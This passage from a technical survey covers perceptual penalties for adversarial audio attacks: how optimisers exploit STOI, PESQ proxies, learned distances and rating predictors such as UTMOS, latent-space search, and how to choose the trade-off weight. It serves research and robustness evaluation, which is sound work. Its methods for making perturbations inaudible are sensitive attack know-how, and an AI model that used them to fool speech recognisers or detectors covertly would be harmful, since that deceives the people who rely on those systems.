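Suppose the amplitudes in one band follow this pattern, with gaps between the words in frames 1, 2 and 6:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| With steady noise of amplitude 5 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 11.2 | 5.1 |

The noise raises the level in the gaps by 14 dB, and the SNR over the six frames is only 6 dB, so anyone would hear it. The correlation is still 0.995 because the two rows rise and fall together. Repeating the pattern five times to fill a 30-frame segment does not change the result.

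Real noise fluctuates from frame to frame, so it lowers the score more than this idealised hiss does. For about four hours of adversarial Polish speech at an SNR of 27 dB, *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports an average STOI of 0.97, described as near-perfect intelligibility, but an average PESQ of only 3.0. The paper attributes the lower PESQ mainly to steady background noise between the words and says the perturbations "may be faintly audible during pauses". The two scores diverge further when the noise is louder. In Kim and colleagues' recordings with background noise at an SNR of 15 dB, STOI averaged 0.869 and PESQ 1.72.

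Clipping makes STOI even more tolerant of noise in the gaps. If a click raises the amplitude in frame 1 from 1 to 30, which is louder than any of the speech, the correlation falls to 0.27 without clipping but only to 0.87 with it. Taal and colleagues intended this, because noise between words has little effect on how well people understand speech, even when the noise is easy to hear.

Some loud perturbations have little or no effect on the STOI score. A 6,000 Hz whistle disappears when the program resamples the recording, so STOI stays at 1 however loud the whistle is. The program also discards long pauses, such as the five-second pause in the earlier clip, which is 43 dB below the speech. Noise as loud as the speech could fill that pause and affect only a few frames near the join.

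A STOI penalty is therefore suitable when the only claim is that the speech will remain intelligible. Some voice-protection systems use it for a stronger claim, such as the version of SafeSpeech in *RVCBench*, which can include a STOI term "to ensure imperceptibility", although STOI cannot ensure this on its own.

### STOI as a loss

An optimiser can use STOI almost unchanged, and researchers have trained speech-enhancement networks on it since at least *End-to-End Waveform Utterance Enhancement for Direct Evaluation Metrics Optimization* (2017). The only non-smooth step in the comparison is the minimum in the clipping formula, which is differentiable except at the point where clipping begins. ESTOI has no clipping step.

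The published versions leave out different parts of STOI. Kolbæk and colleagues skip the step that removes silent frames, having already trimmed the silence from their training recordings, and describe the result as essentially identical to STOI. Kim and colleagues skip the resampling. *On the Relationship Between Short-Time Objective Intelligibility and Short-Time Spectral-Amplitude Mean-Square Error* (2018) analyses an approximation without the scaling and clipping. Of these two omissions, only the clipping affects the result, because scaling alone never changes a correlation.

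Some of these omissions make the loss a better guide to what people hear in an adversarial example, though a less accurate copy of STOI. A loss that keeps the silent frames penalises noise in any pauses left in the recording, and a loss without clipping penalises noise between words more heavily.

The penalty still grows very slowly from a perfect score, where its slope is zero. In the six-frame example, noise of amplitude 3 gives a penalty of 0.002 and noise of amplitude 5 gives 0.005. Unless the trade-off weight is large, a penalty that small will have little influence on the attack.

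### Differentiable versions of PESQ

Kim and colleagues' proxy for PESQ omits the recursive filter, the time alignment and the second alignment of badly matched stretches. They argue that the last omission has no substantial effect when the recordings are already aligned. Their evidence that the proxy tracks PESQ is indirect. Adding it to a denoiser's training raised the real PESQ score from 1.65 to 1.89 on speech with noise at 0 dB SNR, and from 2.41 to 2.54 at 15 dB.

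PMSQE, a 2018 proxy for PESQ, departs further from the original by replacing its chain of steps with a squared difference between logarithmic spectra, plus terms modelled on hearing. Kolbæk and colleagues plotted both measures for speech with steady noise and with babble. As the SNR rose, PESQ rose and PMSQE (lower is better) fell, which suggests that minimising PMSQE would maximise PESQ.

A denoiser trained on PMSQE reached a better PMSQE value than one trained on the squared difference between spectra (1.05 against 1.19), but its real PESQ score was worse (2.72 against 2.80). The two measures agree on ordinary noise at different levels, but the optimiser produced a kind of error on which they disagree. *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet* (2021) likewise reports that an earlier approximation of PESQ outperformed a plain squared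 error but not a simple perceptual weighting filter.

The public package torch-pesq builds on both lines of work, but skips time alignment and uses a different filter to set the levels. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.973 between real PESQ and a version of torch-pesq with a more robust level estimate, on a standard set of test recordings. They also optimised the samples of six noisy recordings directly, as an attack does, running 25,000 steps to improve the torch-pesq score measured against the clean originals.

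| Measure | Noisy recordings | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| torch-pesq | 1.89 | 4.40 |
| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| ESTOI | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| SI-SNR | 8.49 dB | 0.54 dB |

The gap between 4.40 and 3.76 is the proxy's error. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually began to fall while the torch-pesq score was still improving, so the optimiser was exploiting small differences between the two programs. The fall in POLQA is more serious, because real PESQ also rose while the recordings probably got worse. In informal listening, the researchers heard distortion and found some of the noise stronger than before, which agrees with the POLQA result.

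POLQA was a useful check in this experiment because nobody had optimised for it. For the same reason, it is worth reporting alongside a PESQ penalty. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* similarly reports POLQA and ESTOI for perturbations made without using either. POLQA's usefulness as a check does not show that it would be more reliable than PESQ as a penalty.

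Unlike an attack, which begins with a perfect score and has to avoid lowering it, the experiment began with a poor score and tried to raise it. It therefore shows that badly distorted recordings with high PESQ scores exist, but not that an attack would find them. The risk is still considerable, because the attack loss pushes the optimiser towards changes that do not increase the penalty.

Adversarial examples have to fit the range of a sound file, which closes off one of PESQ's weaknesses. de Oliveira and colleagues found that replacing the first sample of a noisy recording with 666, when samples normally lie between −1 and 1, raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46. The huge click upsets the level alignment, so the program underestimates the noise. The program doesn't count the click itself because it fades each frame in from zero. A click within the normal range is too small to have this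 effect, since even an amplitude of 1 adds less than 0.1% to the total energy of a 10-second clip with an RMS of 0.1.

Other weaknesses can be exploited without illegal sample values. A denoising network that the same group trained only on torch-pesq scored 3.82 on PESQ, high enough to appear state of the art. Its POLQA score, however, was 1.46, compared with 3.11 for the noisy input. Its output contained high-pitched artefacts, and ten audio experts rated it below the unprocessed noisy speech.

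Researchers normally combine a PESQ loss with others to prevent such extremes. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough by comparing three versions of a denoiser, trained with no PESQ term, a moderate one and a strong one. On the standard test recordings, PESQ rose from 2.91 with no PESQ term to 3.56 with the moderate term and 3.73 with the strong one. Twelve audio experts then compared the versions in blind pairs. Overall, the version with no PESQ term came first and the one with the strong term came a distant last. On the standard recordings the first two were close, so a moderate weight did limited harm there, but it did not produce the improvement that the scores implied.

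### Networks trained to predict the score

Another kind of proxy treats PESQ as a black box. A neural network learns to predict PESQ from many recordings with known scores, and the optimiser uses the network's gradient. No one has to decide which steps of PESQ to drop, but the network is reliable only for recordings like those it was trained on. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, used this method to raise a denoiser's real PESQ by 0.18 compared with training on squared error. The PESQNet of the 2021 study predicts the score without the original recording, an approach the next section covers.

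In a 2026 study, de Oliveira and colleagues compared such a network's predictions with real PESQ scores. The network was trained alongside the denoiser, on the same recordings.

| Recordings | Predicted PESQ | Real PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data, noisy | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Similar to the training data, denoised | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Different from the training data, noisy | 1.61 | 1.24 |
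| Different from the training data, denoised | 1.75 | 2.16 |

The network's error changes sign, so unlike a constant error it distorts the slope, which is all an optimiser uses. On the unfamiliar recordings, denoising raised real PESQ by 0.92, but the network predicted a gain of only 0.14. Using the network as a training loss slightly lowered real PESQ on those recordings, to 2.16 from 2.21 without it. Adversarial perturbations are probably even less familiar to a network trained on background noise and denoised speech. An attacker could retrain the network on each new batch of perturbations, but that would require computing the exact score each time.

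### Using the exact score as a gate

If a program has to compute the exact score anyway, it can use that score to accept or reject finished candidates and leave it out of the gradient. This works with any score, including PESQ in its official form, and there is no proxy whose errors an optimiser could exploit. However, a rejection doesn't show how to improve the candidate, so candidates have to come from another source, such as successive versions saved during a gradient attack or a list of ready-made alterations.

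Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) use a gate in the second way in *Proteus*. Their company, Resemble AI, sells a detector of AI-generated speech, and Proteus is its framework for testing how everyday processing affects the detector. It applies chains of alterations drawn from 35 types, including compression, background noise and echo, in about 110 variants. It first tries each alteration alone, keeps those that change the detector's score most, and adds another alteration to each.

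Proteus's gate transcribes the speech with Whisper before and after alteration and requires a word error rate below 0.15 between the transcripts. It also requires a similarity above 0.80 between numerical representations of the speaker's voice. It does not use PESQ or STOI. If a chain fails either test, Proteus discards it without querying the detector. In the reported run on eight recordings, the gate rejected 12,558 of 17,405 candidates, or 72%.

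Some of the chains that passed moved the detector's score for genuine speech by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to make it classify a real voice as fake. The 100 largest changes all affected genuine recordings.

Müller and colleagues say that these chains preserve perceptual quality, but the gate tests only the words and the speaker's identity. One successful chain adds static and then pink noise, which a listener could easily hear. That suits their purpose, because someone trying to discredit a genuine recording needs it to remain recognisable and can pass it off as a poor copy. They would need a different gate to test for inaudible changes. A typical example from *TransferBreaker* would fail a minimum PESQ of 4.0 but pass a minimum STOI of 0.95. A gate that relies on a speech recogniser would also be a poor choice for attacks on speech recognition, because an inaudible perturbation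 could fool Whisper and so fail the gate.

The 72% rejection rate shows how inefficient it is to search without a gradient. Müller and colleagues propose a program that would learn to avoid alterations that often fail, by receiving a small negative reward whenever a chain fails the gate, but they have not finished evaluating it. Better search would also bring back some of the problems of optimising against a proxy. Even without a gradient, a program that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the most damaging ones that pass will tend to select those with faults the score doesn't detect.

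## Learned measures of audio quality and how an optimiser exploits them

PESQ and STOI are hand-designed formulas, and researchers who want a gradient have to approximate them. They can instead train a neural network on listeners' judgements. Such a network is differentiable, so an optimiser can use it directly as a perceptual penalty. But the penalty is then a machine-learning model much like the one under attack, and an optimiser can fool both.

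### Distances trained on "same or different"

Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, asked people online whether two speech clips of about 2.5 seconds were exactly the same. Their program used each person's earlier answers to choose the next pair, keeping the difference between the clips close to the smallest that person could detect. They collected about 55,000 answers, split almost evenly between "same" and "different". The differences came from ordinary faults, such as background noise at SNRs from 2 to 66 dB, echo, compression, clicks and dropouts.

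Their measure, DPAM, passes both clips through a 14-layer network and compares the outputs of every layer:

$$D(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{T_l C_l}\left\|\,w_l \odot \left(F_l(x)-F_l(x')\right)\right\|_1$$

F_l(x) is the output of layer l, a grid of T_l time steps by C_l channels, and w_l multiplies each channel by its own weight. During training, a second, small network predicted the listener's answer from the distance D.

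DPAM suits a claim of inaudibility because it was trained to predict whether someone who hears both clips can tell them apart. The distance at which its second network assigns equal probability to "same" and "different" could also serve as the limit on the perturbation.

DPAM works less well on faults unlike those in its training data. To try to correct this, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *CDPAM*, first used about 100,000 automatically altered clips, without listeners' judgements, to train the network to recognise when two clips had the same fault. They next trained it on DPAM's judgements, and then on about 30,000 new ones in which people chose which of two altered clips was closer to a reference. The table gives rank correlations with listeners' quality ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

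| Recordings | PESQ | DPAM | CDPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with restored high frequencies (subtle differences) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Speech after echo removal | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Speech after noise reduction | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

CDPAM improves greatly on DPAM only for obvious faults. When listeners chose which of two clips with restored high frequencies sounded closer to the original, DPAM matched 87.7% of their choices and CDPAM matched 75.9%. An inaudible perturbation depends on small differences like these, so the newer CDPAM is not clearly the better penalty.

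Both measures have worked as training losses for speech denoisers. Fine-tuning a denoiser with CDPAM as a loss raised listeners' average rating from 3.73 to 4.07 out of 5, although PESQ barely changed. Denoising is an easier case than an attack because the denoiser's other losses also pull its output towards a clean recording.

Neither measure was designed for music. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025), 200 volunteers compared altered music clips with the originals. CDPAM's rank correlation with their choices was 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.26 of plain SNR. A new network reached 0.65, but it had been trained on clips with the same six kinds of alteration. The six included changes of pitch and speed, which misalign the samples and make SNR almost meaningless. None of the alterations came from an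 optimiser, so the network's score gives little indication of how it would perform as a penalty.

### A regression on ratings of altered music

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, built a measure from far fewer judgements. They added noise or extra notes to five-second music clips to make 60 pairs of original and altered clips, and 35 students rated the difference in each pair from 0 (imperceptible) to 5 (very noisy). The researchers then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict each pair's average rating from four numbers measuring how far the pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness had changed.

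The prediction, called qDev, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, compared with 0.39 for the length of the perturbation and 0.01 for SNR. The 0.96 probably overstates the model's accuracy, since the paper elsewhere describes the model's error on these pairs as a training error. On music from the finished attack, the mean squared error rose from 0.15 to 0.41 for listeners from the first study and to 0.58 for new listeners. The typical error grew from about 0.4 points to between 0.6 and 0.8.

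qDev provides no gradient, because a random forest's output changes in steps and the pitch calculation is not differentiable. Duan and colleagues therefore restricted the perturbation to the song's own notes played on other instruments, and searched a grid of volumes for the mix with the lowest qDev that still fooled a music copyright detector. In one comparison, adding an instrument changed the loudness more than adding random noise did, but gave a lower qDev (2.23 against 3.86).

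Listeners preferred this method's output to that of a masking-based attack. For classical music, the two groups gave average ratings of 0.71 and 1.61, against about 2.6 for the masking-based version. Rock scored 2.04 and 2.60, which on the study's scale means a noticeable change. When participants heard unfamiliar songs without the original, about 81% of the first group and 70% of the second did not clearly notice anything wrong. These results therefore support the claim that the music sounds unsuspicious better than the claim that the change is inaudible.

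The small search space probably also protected qDev from exploitation. The search could adjust only a few instrument volumes, so it had little room to find sounds that the regression misjudged, whereas a gradient attack can adjust every sample in a recording.

### Predictors that need no original

A rating predictor takes only the altered clip and estimates the average score that listeners would give it, usually from 1 to 5. Widely used examples are DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS. UTMOS learned from ratings of synthetic speech from 187 systems, and its ranking of systems in a 2022 competition had a correlation above 0.9 with listeners' ratings. With g for the predicted score, a penalty could charge for any fall in it:

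$$P(x,\,x+\delta) = \max\left(g(x)-g(x+\delta),\;0\right)$$

A quality measure that scores a clip without a reference suits the case where the listener has no original to compare with. It also tolerates harmless differences, such as a short delay, that greatly lower the SNR. However, a penalty based on this measure does not require the altered clip to resemble the original. A clean recording of a different sentence would incur no penalty, so the objective needs another term to preserve the words and the voice.

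These predictors react to faint ordinary noise. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, added noise to 500 clean clips at an SNR of 25 dB, and the predictors scored the original higher in 98.3% of comparisons. They did much worse at ranking two clean clips from commercial speech synthesisers. The best predictor matched listeners' preference 52.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor may therefore detect added noise and still be a poor guide to small differences in naturalness.

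### Why a falling penalty can mislead

Suppose a learned penalty P equals the true audibility A plus an error e that differs from one perturbation to another. The weighted objective is then

$$L(x+\delta) + \lambda A + \lambda e$$

Making the measure's error e more negative lowers the penalty as much as making the change less audible. Raising the trade-off weight λ strengthens both effects equally, so it can't correct a faulty measure. A small average error on ordinary recordings is weak evidence that the measure will be accurate during optimisation, because the optimiser searches for unusual recordings on which the error is large.

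In *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) showed how large the error can be by attacking DNSMOS, which gives separate scores for speech, background and overall quality. They aimed to change each score above 3 to 1 and each lower score to 5, using perturbations at least 30 dB below the recording's peak. In their published example, a perturbation at −36 dB reduced the scores from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1 each.

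They then gave 35 people 30 pairs of clips, 21 adversarial and nine identical, and asked whether each pair differed. At most ten people answered "different" for any pair, and one of the two pairs that reached ten was identical. This suggests that the perturbations were hard to hear.

Their statistical argument is weaker, because the scores do not rule out that some listeners heard some of the perturbations. Lin and colleagues compare the highest score, 17 correct answers, with the 15 expected from guessing. But someone who answered "identical" every time would get only nine right, so a listener who heard the difference in eight adversarial pairs and called everything else identical would score 17.

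### The attack on UTMOS

Huang and Toda tested UTMOS in both directions in June 2026. They took one utterance from each of 30 speakers, all with a UTMOS score above 4, and ran 50 optimisation steps per attack. Let z be the current recording in whatever form the optimiser adjusts, z₀ the original in that form, and g the UTMOS score. The *score-preserving* attack tries to damage the recording while keeping its score:

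$$\min_z\; -\|z-z_0\|_2 + \lambda_{\text{sp}}\,|g(z)-g(z_0)|$$

The *quality-preserving* attack tries to change the score while leaving the recording as it was:

$$\min_z\; -|g(z)-g(z_0)| + \lambda_{\text{qp}}\,\|z-z_0\|_2$$

Both formulas use Euclidean distance in place of human judgement. The score-preserving attack directly tests UTMOS as a penalty, because its second term is a UTMOS penalty and its first term behaves like an attack loss that rewards any large change.

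They searched in three spaces: the waveform, the mel spectrogram, and the latent space of a neural codec called EnCodec. A mel spectrogram is a short-time spectrum whose frequency bands are spaced roughly to match human hearing, and a network called HiFi-GAN turned it back into sound. EnCodec's encoder compresses a recording into a grid of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the sound from them.

The score-preserving attack worked in all three spaces. It produced recordings with low PESQ whose UTMOS scores stayed close to those of the originals, whereas random noise lowered both scores. In a waveform run that Huang and Toda followed closely, the first step added strong white noise to the recording, and both scores fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise slightly until UTMOS recovered, but PESQ stayed low. A penalty based on UTMOS would therefore have been small for the final recording.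 In the other two spaces, PESQ fell gradually while UTMOS held steady.

In the waveform, this attack gave similar scores at every value of the weight λ_sp tested. In the mel-spectrogram and EnCodec spaces, a low λ_sp let UTMOS fall along with PESQ, so the attack just degraded the speech. A higher λ_sp kept UTMOS up but did not prevent the damage.

The quality-preserving attack was much harder. Huang and Toda measured its success by PESQ minus UTMOS, which would ideally reach 3.5. The best weights gave 0.72 in the waveform, 0.93 in the mel spectrogram and 1.80 in EnCodec's latent space. Raising λ_qp preserved more quality but also brought the UTMOS score back up.

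Fourteen listeners then rated ten samples from each of eight conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. The weights cannot be compared between spaces because each space uses different units of distance.

| Condition | λ_qp | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | – | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| Waveform | 10⁷ | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| Waveform | 10⁶ | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 |
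| Mel spectrogram | 10⁵ | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| Mel spectrogram | 10⁴ | 1.35 | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| EnCodec | 10⁶ | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| EnCodec | 10⁵ | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Listeners rated every attacked version significantly below the original, so no attack lowered the predicted score without also reducing the perceived quality. The attacks still made the predicted scores differ widely from the listeners' ratings. With EnCodec and the higher weight, UTMOS fell by 2.29 points while the listeners' rating fell by 0.96.

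This failure is weak evidence that UTMOS is secure in that direction. Euclidean distance is a crude proxy for quality, and a better one might have led the search to less audible changes. Lin and colleagues had already changed DNSMOS scores by about three points with perturbations that most listeners did not notice, though DNSMOS may be easier to manipulate.

PESQ agreed well with the fourteen listeners, with a correlation of 0.90 across individual samples and 0.96 across the eight conditions. UTMOS had a correlation of only 0.68, calculated from the averages in the table. But the optimiser had worked against UTMOS under a Euclidean penalty, and its objective did not reward it for exploiting PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues' experiment showed that PESQ becomes much less trustworthy once an optimiser works on it. PESQ's correlations therefore support using it to check perturbations made without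 it, but do not show that it would be safe as the penalty. The ratings also ranged from about 2 to 4.5, so the correlations mostly reflect large differences in quality.

Huang and Toda sent no score-preserving samples to the listeners, because PESQ and their own listening had already shown severe damage.

### Choosing or repairing the predictor

Some speech quality predictors are easier to exploit than others. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, ran the same attack on four of them. They trained a small network by trial and error, using only the predictor's scores, to find a fixed-size shift of EnCodec's latent values that raised the score. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 and at least one independent measure, such as ESTOI or the word error rate, worsened.

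On average, the attack succeeded on 89.6% of utterances for NISQA, 20.5% for SSL-MOS, 13.6% for DNSMOS and 5.7% for UTMOS. The low figure for UTMOS is compatible with Huang and Toda's results, because their attack used UTMOS's gradients, had no limit on the size of the change and only needed to keep the score high. Alavi and Williamson describe their attack as mild, and they ran no listening test.

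An optimiser that uses a predictor as its penalty can also use the predictor's gradients. Using gradients and a peak limit of 0.002, Alavi and Williamson fooled SSL-MOS on 99.9% of utterances, although they warn that success rates for different kinds of attack are not strictly comparable.

Retraining a predictor on the examples that fooled it has given limited protection. Lin and colleagues retrained DNSMOS this way and cut its average error under attack by more than half, but they tested it only on perturbations made against the old version. Alavi and Williamson ran new attacks on the retrained predictor, SSL-MOS. After three rounds of retraining on EnCodec attacks, the gradient attack still fooled it every time. Training on several kinds of attack reduced the success rate to 84%, but the predictor's rank correlation with listeners on unfamiliar recordings dropped from 0.73 to 0.55.

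### Several unlike measures and a held-out check

An objective can combine several measures, so that a recording that exploits one is still penalised by the others. The evidence comes from training speech generators and denoisers, where the predicted rating serves as a reward. Asonitis and colleagues found that optimising a single predictor drove its score towards the maximum while the speech got worse according to other predictors and human listeners. An equally weighted combination was less prone to this. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) used the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and one minus the word error rate, and listeners preferred the resulting speech to that from any version trained on a single measure.

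The measures have to differ in kind, because networks trained on similar ratings can share the same errors. When Alavi and Williamson trained a denoiser to raise its SSL-MOS score, NISQA rose by 0.34 and UTMOS by 0.02, as if the audio had improved. But PESQ fell by 0.23, ESTOI by 0.06 and a ratio similar to SI-SNR by 6.1 dB. Adding NISQA to the objective would probably have made the problem worse, whereas adding PESQ or ESTOI would have penalised the change.

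A combination of quality measures is still a single function with a gradient, and an optimiser with enough freedom may find a recording that scores well on every measure but sounds bad. It therefore helps to keep one measure out of the optimisation and use it only on the finished recordings. Huang and Toda chose PESQ, and avoided NISQA and DNSMOS because those might be fragile too. The held-out measure is no longer independent if someone uses it to choose the trade-off weight or the best of many candidates.

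### Searching in a codec's latent space

Instead of changing the penalty, an optimiser can restrict the kinds of sound it is able to produce. If Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder of a codec, it adds a shift η to the latent values, and the perturbation becomes

$$\delta = \mathrm{Dec}\left(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+\eta\right) - x$$

A decoder that has learned to reproduce speech tends to turn a small latent shift into a speech-like change, such as a slightly different voice quality, whereas a waveform attack would often add hiss. Huang and Toda hypothesise that this is why their latent-space attacks progress more smoothly.

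The listeners' ratings partly support EnCodec. At a UTMOS score of about 1.4 to 1.5, they gave the EnCodec version 3.11 and the waveform version 2.69. The mel-spectrogram version, whose decoder was trained on clean speech alone, scored only 1.96, so a decoder that favours clean speech evidently does not guarantee good quality.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, use latent-space search to protect conversations from automatic transcription. Their system, AudioShield, adds one universal shift to the latent values of any utterance. They report that it sounds better than earlier universal perturbations in both automatic and human evaluations. However, those perturbations were harshly noisy, and AudioShield aims only to keep the speech good enough for the other person to understand, so the results do not show that latent-space changes are inaudible.

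The method also introduces an error that no weight can remove, because the decoder does not return the original recording exactly. Even with η = 0, δ is not zero. Alavi and Williamson found that encoding and decoding alone shifted the predicted ratings by between −0.10 and +0.14. They compare attacked recordings with the encoded and decoded version, which correctly isolates the effect of the attack. A claim of inaudibility requires a comparison with the original, because a listener would hear the codec's errors as well as the attack's.

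Restricting the search to EnCodec's latent space does not make quality predictors reliable either. In that space, Huang and Toda's score-preserving attack fooled UTMOS, and Alavi and Williamson fooled NISQA on nine out of ten utterances.

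## How the trade-off weight behaves and how it is set

If the trade-off weight is too high, the attack fails, and if it is too low, the perturbation may be more audible than necessary. The right value depends on the recording, the model and the penalty, so many programs search for it or adjust it as they run.

### What the weight measures

At a smooth minimum of the weighted objective, the slope is zero in every direction:

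$$\nabla L(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\nabla P(x,\,x+\delta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\|\nabla P\|}$$

The gradients of the attack loss and the penalty point in opposite directions, and λ is the ratio of their lengths. In the two-sample toy clip, the score's gradient has length 5 and the penalty's gradient is the perturbation δ itself, so a weight of 25 gives δ a length of 5/25 = 0.2. At this weight, one more unit of penalty is worth accepting only if it lowers the attack loss by at least 25.

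The weight is measured in attack loss per unit of penalty, so rescaling either term changes the weight needed for the same trade-off. For example, if the penalty is the squared length of δ, storing samples between −1 and 1 instead of as whole numbers up to 32,768 makes the penalty about a billion times smaller. The weight must then be larger by the same factor.

Sometimes no single factor converts the weight for one penalty into the weight for another. For example, when Qin and colleagues replaced decibels with powers in their masking penalty, the penalty grew far more where the masking threshold was high than where it was low.

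The length of the clip matters too. Steady noise has twice the squared length in a clip that lasts twice as long, whereas its average excess over the masking threshold stays the same. Ettenhofer and colleagues multiply their penalty by

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{length of a reference clip}}{\text{length of this clip}}}$$

so that one starting weight can serve every recording. For a clip four times as long as the reference, β is 0.5. This exactly offsets the growth of ‖δ‖₂ for steady noise. Their masking penalty, however, is an average and doesn't grow with length, so the same factor weakens it on long clips.

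A perturbation also affects some models more strongly than others. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence from images that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between samples and between models. For example, *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used the same attack on handwritten digits and colour photographs, but began its search for the weight at 100 for the digits and at 1 for the photographs. In audio, the useful weights in Huang and Toda's attacks on UTMOS also spanned several powers of ten.

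### An example with one variable

Suppose the only thing the optimiser can adjust is the size δ of a perturbation, and the objective is

$$\max(0,\; m - g\delta) + \lambda\delta^2, \qquad m = 1,\; g = 10$$

Here m is the original recording's distance from the wrong output, and g is the rate at which the perturbation reduces that distance. The attack succeeds once δ reaches m/g, which is 0.1.

For a perturbation δ below 0.1, the attack loss has a slope of −10 and the penalty has a slope of 2λδ, so the two balance at δ = 5/λ. A weight of 100 gives δ = 0.05, half the size needed, and the attack fails. For any positive weight up to 50, 5/λ is at least 0.1. The attack loss is flat beyond 0.1, so a larger perturbation would only increase the penalty, and the minimum is at exactly 0.1 whether the weight is 0.001 or 50.

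The largest weight that works is g²/(2m), where g is the model's sensitivity and m is the recording's distance from the wrong output. If this weight is 50, doubling the distance lowers it to 25, while doubling the sensitivity instead raises it to 200.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, behaves differently because it keeps falling after the attack has succeeded. With two possible outputs, the loss is ln(1 + e^(m − gδ)). The table compares the solutions.

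| Weight λ | δ with the loss that stops at success | δ with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.06 (fails) |
| 100 | 0.05 (fails) | 0.03 (fails) |

With cross-entropy, only a weight of 25 gives the smallest successful perturbation. A weight of 0.1 gives one more than five times as large. Using an attack loss that stops decreasing once the attack succeeds can therefore make the weight much easier to choose. Carlini and Wagner's earlier study of images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), listed seven candidate losses, including cross-entropy and several that stop decreasing at success.

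Stopping exactly at success leaves the result fragile, so some attacks add a margin. The loss that Abdoli and colleagues used for universal perturbations becomes flat only when the wrong answer leads by κ, which they set to 40 for untargeted attacks and 10 for targeted ones. In the one-variable example, a margin of κ raises the required δ to (m + κ)/g and lowers the largest workable weight to g²/(2(m + κ)). In Abdoli and colleagues' experiments, a larger κ made more attacks succeed but lowered the SNR.

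### Compromises that no weight reaches

Trying every possible weight can still miss the best perturbation. Suppose an optimiser can choose among three perturbations, and the attack succeeds when the attack loss is below 7.

| Perturbation | Distortion | Attack loss | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 + 5λ |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10λ |

B is the quieter of the two successful perturbations, but no value of λ selects it, because B beats A only if λ is below 0.8 and beats C only if λ is above 1.2. As λ increases, the solution jumps from C to A at λ = 1. A distortion budget of 5 selects B directly.

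On a graph of attack loss against distortion, B lies above the straight line from A to C. The weighted form can reach only points on the lower edge of the convex hull of all the possible results. Where the frontier of best compromises rises above that edge, the gradients of the two terms can still cancel, but they do so at a maximum of the weighted loss along the frontier, and an optimiser moves away from it.

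Enforcing a budget requires a projection, which is easy for energy but may be hard for a perceptual measure, so *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a weighted penalty for its colour-based distance between images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines the two approaches by using a penalty that is zero inside the budget and has an adaptive weight. With the penalty λ·max(0, D − 5), where D is the distortion, the three perturbations score 10, 6 and 5λ, so B has the lowest score for every weight above 1.2.

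### Fixed weights and repeated searches

The simplest method is to choose one weight in preliminary experiments and keep it fixed. Abdoli and colleagues multiplied their attack loss by 0.2 in untargeted attacks and by 0.15 in targeted ones. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) adds an imperceptibility term and an acoustic-feature term to its attack loss, so it needs two weights.

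Abdoli and colleagues also offer a proof that their method converges to a solution of the minimum-distortion problem. A footnote limits the proof to convex problems, which excludes neural networks, and to a margin of zero. They also assume that the perturbation the method converges to fools the model. The one-variable example is convex and has no margin, yet with λ = 100 the method converges to a perturbation that fails. A fixed weight therefore does not guarantee success even when the problem is convex.

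A search repeats the whole attack with different weights. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a study of images, gives this version, in which c multiplies the attack loss:

```
c = 0.001
repeat 9 times:
    run the whole attack with weight c
    if it succeeds:
        c becomes the upper bound
    else:
        c becomes the lower bound
    if there is an upper bound so far:
        c = halfway between the two bounds
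    else:
        c = 10 × c
return the successful result with the best quality score
```

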